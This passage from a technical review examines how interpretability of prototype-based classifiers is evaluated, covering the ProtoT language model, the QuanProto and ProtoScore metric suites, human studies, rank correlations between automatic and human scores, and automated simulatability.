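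No tabular dataset has agreed concepts to check prototypes against. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose generating tables with known combinations of values built in, as a counterpart to CUB. Because these tables would be synthetic, they would be closer to FunnyBirds than to CUB and would have the same weakness as FunnyBirds, which is that a model might behave differently on real records.

### Prototypes in a language model

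Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, use prototypes for a different purpose, to control how information moves through text in a language model. The model, ProtoT, predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each layer has 32 prototypes, each controlling one channel that carries information. The model compares every token with the prototypes and sends more of the token's information into the channels whose prototypes match it best. Each channel keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less. Later tokens receive information from the channels whose prototypes match them.

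The model doesn't use these prototypes as votes for an answer or replace them with training examples. To find out what a prototype represents, Yordanov and colleagues collect the ten passages that activate it most and mark the tokens with the strongest activation. They then ask another language model, GPT-5.1, to name the main theme, score how distinct it is and how many passages contain it, and count the unrelated themes. This resembles measuring purity, but with a language model instead of part annotations.

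For comparison, they scored an ordinary transformer in two ways. They examined its attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to split the transformer's internal signals into separate features.

| What GPT-5.1 scored | Clarity of theme (1–10) | Coverage of theme (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT's prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
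| Autoencoder features, highest variance | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Autoencoder features, most frequent | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Null baseline | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

ProtoT has the best average on each score, but its lead over the better set of autoencoder features is small, and almost zero on coverage. Its prototypes also average nearly four themes each, so a single name leaves out much of what a typical prototype responds to. The null baseline is a useful comparison because the judge scores even that well above the minimum. Yordanov and colleagues warn that the labels are approximations and should not be treated as ground truth. People could check these labels more easily than a mammogram, since anyone who reads English can judge whether ten passages are about the same thing.

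A separate experiment tested whether the named prototypes affect the output. Disrupting one labelled "female" lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, while disrupting one labelled "male" raised it by up to 17.0%. Disrupting a control prototype had little effect. But the average drop for "women" was only 3.1%, and disrupting a prototype related to mental health lowered the probability of "mental" by 0.7% on average. Overall prediction quality changed little in most cases. The experiment gives stronger evidence than a theme score does that a prototype's effect is related to its name, but it doesn't show that the name covers everything the prototype does.

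### Which measures carry over?

Measures that depend only on the model's calculations transfer most easily to other data. The others need new labels, suitable participants or a new definition of the highlighted region.

| Measure | Medical images | Tables | ProtoT's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prototypes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Effect of removing a prototype | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
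| Part consistency and purity | Need marked abnormalities | Need known combinations of values | Need labelled themes |
| Change in a match when the rest of the input changes | Unchanged | Change the columns not shown | Change the words not shown |
| Movement of the highlighted box | Unchanged | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| People's ability to spot wrong predictions | Needs clinicians | Needs people who know the subject | No counterpart without a label to judge |

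Researchers can measure perturbation stability in medical images without part labels by using the variant by Huang and colleagues, which compares the boxes before and after adding noise. This would show whether the match stays in place, but not whether it stays on the same abnormality.

Deletion tests need more care with medical images and tables. A black patch looks odd in a bird photograph but could pass for background in a mammogram. In a table, replacing an income with zero describes someone with no income rather than removing the information. An evaluator could instead substitute values from other rows, but some combinations would be impossible, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate.

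A version of the receptive-field problem also occurs in text. In ProtoT's later layers, a token's vector already contains information from earlier tokens. A prototype may therefore mark the word "she" because of a name several words earlier, and a user who sees only the marked word would misread the match. Replacing the name while keeping "she" would show how much the match depended on the name.

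## Do the scores agree with each other and with people?

Researchers can compare prototype models using dozens of scores, which often favour different models. Two benchmark suites from 2025, QuanProto and ProtoScore, each collect many of these scores. QuanProto reports them separately, while ProtoScore averages them into one overall score.

### Twenty-two metrics for three models

Schlinge and colleagues built QuanProto, an open-source library of 22 metrics, 13 of them new. The metrics cover five of the Co-12 properties: completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. Some formulas are used for several properties. For example, one measures the distance between two best matches on the feature grid. This distance should be small between a prototype's matches before and after adding noise, and large between the matches of two different prototypes in the same image.

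The completeness test resembles the misalignment benchmark by Sacha and colleagues, but it uses PRP to highlight regions and adds random noise instead of optimised noise outside them. The continuity test changes brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, noise, sharpness and JPEG quality at once.

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, each with a ResNet50, on four datasets. The table shows results for two of them: CUB, which covers 200 bird species, and NICO, which covers ten kinds of animal. They split NICO so that backgrounds differed between training and test photographs. A prototype counts as active if its similarity score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the image.

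| Model | Accuracy, birds | Active prototypes per image, birds | Accuracy, animals | Active prototypes per image, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 1,348 | 90.0% | 16 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,262 | 90.2% | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 168 | 89.9% | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 68 | 91.4% | 71 |

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three. It was the most accurate on all four datasets, its matches moved least when the image changed, and its prototypes matched clearly different places. But on the animal photographs it had over 20 times as many active prototypes as ProtoPool, and on birds its highlighted regions included more background than ProtoPNet's. Calling PIP-Net the most interpretable therefore means giving its advantages more weight than these weaknesses.

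The pruned ProtoPNet follows a suggestion by Chen and colleagues to remove prototypes that seem to show background. Pruning removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes but hardly changed how much background the rest highlighted. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign that the removed prototypes had mattered to the classification. However, accuracy varied by more than that between training runs.

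All the models scored low on part consistency, with PIP-Net slightly ahead, but QuanProto calculates this score differently from Huang and colleagues. It measures how often each body part falls inside a prototype's box, then averages these frequencies over the parts. If the average includes all 15 parts, as the formula suggests, a prototype that always shows only the crown scores 1/15, or about 7%, while one whose box always contains the whole bird scores 100%. A low score may therefore mean that a prototype covers few body parts, which most people would consider a good thing.

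Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype stood for from a single image, but the guess often failed when they compared the test image with the nearest training patch. This happened even with PIP-Net, which had the best scores but still produced matches they found hard to understand.

### What an average assumes

*From Confusion to Clarity* introduces ProtoScore, which gives a model nine scores between 0 and 1 and averages them with equal weight. Seven measure Co-12 properties, and the other two measure how well the prototypes represent the training data and how clearly the data fall into clusters.

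The paper applies ProtoScore to time series, such as recordings of single heartbeats that a model labels normal or abnormal. It compares two methods, MAP and MSP, each with four prototypes. MAP compresses the data with a network and then clusters the compressed data to find prototypes, while MSP learns its prototypes together with the classifier. The table gives the scores of the last model trained on the heartbeats with each method.

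| Score | What earns a high score | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Inputs get the same label as their prototypes | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | Different training runs produce similar prototypes | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Continuity | Slight noise hardly changes the nearest prototype | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | Prototypes are far apart | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Covariate complexity | Prototypes fit their own cluster and no other | 0.69 | 0.61 |
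| Compactness | There are few prototypes | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | Inputs are close to their nearest prototype | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Input completeness | Most clusters have a prototype near their centre | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Cohesion of latent space | The data form clearly separate clusters | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| **Total** | | **0.66** | **0.61** |

MAP has the higher average only because of its input completeness score. Without that score, the averages would be 0.67 for MAP and 0.68 for MSP. *From Confusion to Clarity* calls correctness and consistency crucial in healthcare. If those two scores counted three times as much as the others, both methods would average 0.66.

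An equal-weight average treats a gain of 0.1 on any score as equally valuable and lets a strength on one score make up for a weakness on another. The paper warns that a high total can hide poor correctness. It also finds that some scores, such as input completeness and confidence, tend to rise together. When two scores partly measure the same thing, the average counts it twice.

Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking of part-prototype networks. In the comparison by Carretero and colleagues, LucidPPN had a consistency of 71.2% and a stability of 66.3%, while PIP-Net had 49.8% and 89.7%. The average depends on how much weight consistency receives:

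| Weight on consistency | Weight on stability | LucidPPN | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 69.2 | 65.8 |

LucidPPN ranks first when consistency has more than about 52% of the weight. A user cannot tell from either paper's experiments whether consistency should have that much weight, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

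The formula that converts a measurement into a score between 0 and 1 can have the same effect as a weight. ProtoScore calculates compactness from the number of prototypes, M:

compactness = e^(−0.08 × (M − 1))

A model with ten prototypes scores 0.49 for compactness. ProtoTree, with roughly 200 prototypes, and ProtoPNet, with 2,000, would both score almost exactly zero, so this formula would not reflect that ProtoTree has a tenth as many. With a constant of 0.0005 instead of 0.08, ProtoTree would score 0.90 and ProtoPNet 0.37, and compactness could decide the ranking. ProtoPNet also lacks the decoder that ProtoScore needs, so an evaluator couldn't apply the whole suite to it unchanged.

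A perfect score can also be easy to obtain. ProtoScore's correctness is the share of inputs that receive the same label as their prototype, so a classifier that labeled every heartbeat normal would score 1.00. One MSP model scored 1.00 after a single pass through the training data, when its classification loss was 0.64. A model that gave each of the two classes a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so the MSP model had learned very little.

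### Are human studies too subjective?

Huang and colleagues created their consistency and stability scores partly because they considered human studies labour-intensive and unable to guarantee reproducible results. They describe HIVE's results as subjective. Davoodi and colleagues reply in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that automatic metrics are useful but "are not a replacement for human evaluation".

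The objection that human studies take too much effort is fair. HIVE needed 950 participants, and the experiments by Davoodi and colleagues involved 5,548 comparisons and 607 explanations. Few researchers could repeat studies of that size every time they changed a training setting, whereas software can recalculate a consistency score overnight.

The objection about subjectivity is weaker, because the score itself depends on human judgment. Crowd workers annotated the parts in CUB, and researchers chose the 72-pixel box and the threshold of 0.8. Anyone can reproduce the score, but that doesn't mean it measures what people understand.

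Human judgements can be reproducible too. Davoodi and colleagues repeated their prototype experiment with new pictures and the extra answers "both" and "none". The five networks that Huang and colleagues also tested ranked in the same order as before: TesNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet. The ranking by matches was less stable, with Deformable ProtoPNet rising from fifth to third.

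Kim and colleagues raise a different objection to automatic metrics, arguing that they don't measure how useful an explanation is to someone making a decision. In their comparison, automatic scores predicted people's results poorly. The comparison covered only heatmaps, because the metrics available to them didn't apply to prototypes. Huang and colleagues later introduced metrics that do.

*ProtoSSL* (2026) argues that researchers must measure separately for each model whether people find its matches similar. Its model learns prototypes from heart recordings before it is given any diagnoses. Seven final-year medical students reviewed 20 recordings that both this model and a conventionally trained one had labelled correctly. They judged whether the prototypes were good examples of a diagnosis and whether the matches were convincing. The study was much smaller than HIVE, so testing every model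 with people needn't be too expensive. But because it left out wrong predictions, it can't show whether the explanations help people notice errors.

Both sides could be right if automatic scores predicted human judgements well. Researchers could then use automatic scores most of the time, since they are easier to obtain, and occasionally check them with people.

### Comparing the two rankings

Huang et al. and Davoodi et al. tested five of the same designs, so their results allow a rough comparison between consistency and human judgement. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the two papers' published tables. The table gives each model's percentage and its rank among the five.

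| Model | Consistency score, ResNet34 | Prototypes accepted by people | Matches accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 53.3% (1st) | 95.18% (1st) | 42.98% (1st) |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% (2nd) | 60.26% (5th) | 35.03% (3rd) |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% (3rd) | 61.11% (4th) | 31.71% (5th) |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% (4th) | 65.50% (3rd) | 40.41% (2nd) |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% (5th) | 89.56% (2nd) | 34.97% (4th) |

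Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if there is no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For consistency and accepted prototypes, the squared differences are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. For accepted matches, the squared differences are 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

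A correlation of 0 with accepted prototypes is not very surprising, because people could accept a clear picture of a wing even if the prototype matched heads and tails in other photographs.

Accepted matches are a closer counterpart, since a person should reject a wing prototype that matches a head. The correlation of 0.5 is in the expected direction, but five models are too few to conclude much. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.5 would still occur 22.5% of the time. With five models, the correlation would have to be at least 0.9 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

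The result is also fragile. Deformable ProtoPNet's matches were accepted only 0.06 percentage points more often than ProtoTree's, and if those two models swapped places, the correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Using people's forced choices instead of the acceptance rates would give a correlation of 0.1. TesNet ranks first in every column. Without it, the correlation with accepted matches is 0, and the correlation with accepted prototypes is −1 because the other four models are in exactly the opposite order.

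The two papers also used different networks and images. Huang and colleagues' figures come from a ResNet34 tested on CUB's bird images, while Davoodi and colleagues used a ResNet18 and combined their results for birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The choice of network may not matter much, because the five designs ranked in the same order for consistency on all five networks that Huang and colleagues tested. The datasets could matter more. ProtoPool trained poorly on cars, which may have lowered its human scores but couldn't affect its consistency on birds.

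Stability predicts the human results no better than consistency does. On ResNet34, its correlation is 0.1 with accepted prototypes and 0.3 with accepted matches. Accuracy on ResNet34 puts the five models in the same order as consistency, so ranking them by accuracy would have predicted the human results equally well. The consistency score isn't redundant, though, because it can distinguish between prototypes within a model.

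Human measures don't agree closely with one another either. The correlation between accepted prototypes and accepted matches is also 0.5, largely because people liked ProtoTree's prototypes but not its matches. In HIVE, participants chose the right bird more often with ProtoPNet's explanations than with ProtoTree's. This fits the two models' ranking by consistency but not their ranking by accepted prototypes. Researchers therefore have to specify which human judgement or task an automatic score should predict.

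Comparing individual prototypes would be a much better test than comparing five models. For each prototype, researchers could calculate the largest share of its matches that fall on a single part. They could then show people several matches for each of a few hundred prototypes and check whether people accept matches more often when the prototype has a higher share. All the data would come from one trained network and one set of photographs, so differences between designs couldn't distort the result.

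### Training towards the metric

Publishing rankings based on a score gives researchers more incentive to raise it. Huang and colleagues proposed the consistency score and, in the same paper, a network designed to raise it. They didn't train the network on the part annotations used to compute the score, but they also didn't test whether people found its explanations easier to understand.

A network could also get a high consistency score without becoming more informative. If all ten prototypes of every species matched the bird's head, consistency could reach 100%, because the score doesn't detect repetition.

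QuanProto's results show how training can give a model an advantage on a particular test. PIP-Net scored well on continuity, which Schlinge and colleagues say is expected because the model trains on altered copies of image patches. They also trained all three models with changes to colour and brightness to improve the models' continuity results.

The advantage is real, because users benefit when a match holds under a change in lighting. But a model's success on a property it was trained for is weak evidence that it will do well on others. PIP-Net scored well on continuity, yet its pictures still contained mismatches.

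Sacha and colleagues' alignment loss is an even more direct case, because it masks almost the same surroundings that their benchmark disturbs. Researchers could keep a different kind of test, or a human study, out of development, just as they keep test photographs out of training.

### No shared protocol

Elhadri and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate the explanations of part-prototype networks. Their survey, which they later updated to cover papers up to the end of 2025, includes 45 papers on methods, five surveys and only three analysis papers. It sorts the open problems into four groups:

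- **Prototypes:** models learn too many of them, and many are redundant or have no clear meaning.
- **Methodology:** training is complicated and sometimes unstable, there is little theory, and evaluation isn't standardised.
- **Generalisation:** most models classify images with a single label, and 42 of the 53 papers are about images.
- **Safety and practical use:** models can learn misleading shortcuts, and users lack convenient ways to inspect and correct them.

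The survey lists proposed solutions to problems in the first three groups but found no papers that addressed the fourth.

Elhadri and colleagues say that simple automatic measures don't generalise well to more complicated comparisons, such as between different models or combinations of models. They add that tests with experts on real tasks are rare because of the cost, and that too few datasets have part annotations. They recommend comparing and revising the existing metrics, creating more synthetic datasets like FunnyBirds, and building the results into established evaluation software. They also want metrics for specific fields such as medicine, which would make explanations more useful there but results harder to compare across fields.

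Without a shared protocol, PIP-Net's published scores are hard to compare. The PIP-Net paper reported a purity of 0.92 on training photographs, Carretero and colleagues gave the model a consistency of 49.8%, and Schlinge and colleagues described its consistency as low, but each paper used a different formula. Schlinge and colleagues also reduced PIP-Net's feature grid from 28 by 28 positions to 7 by 7 so that all the models would have the same grid. They consider this fairer, and they blame it for most of an eight-point loss of accuracy compared with the original paper. It may also have made PIP-Net's matches less precise. Using the same settings for every model makes a comparison easier to interpret, but it can disadvantage a model whose design depends on different settings.

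QuanProto and ProtoScore don't solve this problem, because they define shared Co-12 properties differently. For example, QuanProto includes the distance between matches in an image when it measures contrastivity, while ProtoScore measures only the distance between prototype vectors. New measures also continue to appear. Soria and colleagues developed a strict test of whether a set of matches guarantees the label, then extended it to a range of prototype designs so that researchers can compare those designs.

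Under a shared protocol, papers could at least report the same few scores with the same formulas, name the method used to draw the regions, and include the spread between training runs. They wouldn't have to combine the scores into a single total. *From Confusion to Clarity* suggests letting users set their own weights, which would at least make the value judgement explicit.

### Can a language model stand in for people?

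If human studies are too expensive and automatic scores are unreliable, a language model might be able to replace the human participants. In automated simulatability, the language model sees examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts what the classifier will do with new inputs. A useful explanation should make the language model's predictions more accurate.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tests this approach on classifiers that sort texts, for instance by emotion or by a person's profession. Half of the test texts are ones the classifier mislabelled, so a language model that solved the task perfectly and ignored the classifier would predict the classifier's output 50% of the time. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the class names. They must therefore have made at least 40%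 of the same errors as the classifier without seeing any of its predictions, presumably because the same texts were misleading for both.

Explanations did little to improve the language models' predictions. Three of the four models predicted slightly better with explanations, and the fourth predicted better without them. On one set of professions, a helpful explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and a poor one linked it to "professor" and "faculty". Both led to an average score of 71.2%. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

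Hiding the class names stops the language model from solving the task itself, but it also raises the scores of explanations that leak those names. A baseline that gave only the name of the predicted class as its explanation beat every genuine method.

Explanations helped the language models more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the paper doesn't claim that models ignore explanations entirely. The experiments used fairly small language models, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, and didn't include prototypes or images. The much stronger models now available may make better use of an explanation.

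A more capable language model could also make the shortcut worse, because a model that recognises a red tanager can reject the label "cardinal" without using a prototype. The paper therefore recommends new or difficult tasks. For prototype networks, researchers could generate birds of invented species, as FunnyBirds does, and check whether the language model's answers change when the prototype pictures are blank.

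Language models that can read images might be better suited to judging whether two patches look alike than to predicting the classifier's output. GPT-5.1 similarly judged the themes of ProtoT's text prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues have published the anonymised data from their experiments, which could help researchers check such judgements against people's.

Even if a language model agreed with people about patches, it could not replace them in every study. If it rejected most of the wrong predictions that HIVE's participants believed, researchers who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the explanations help people notice errors.
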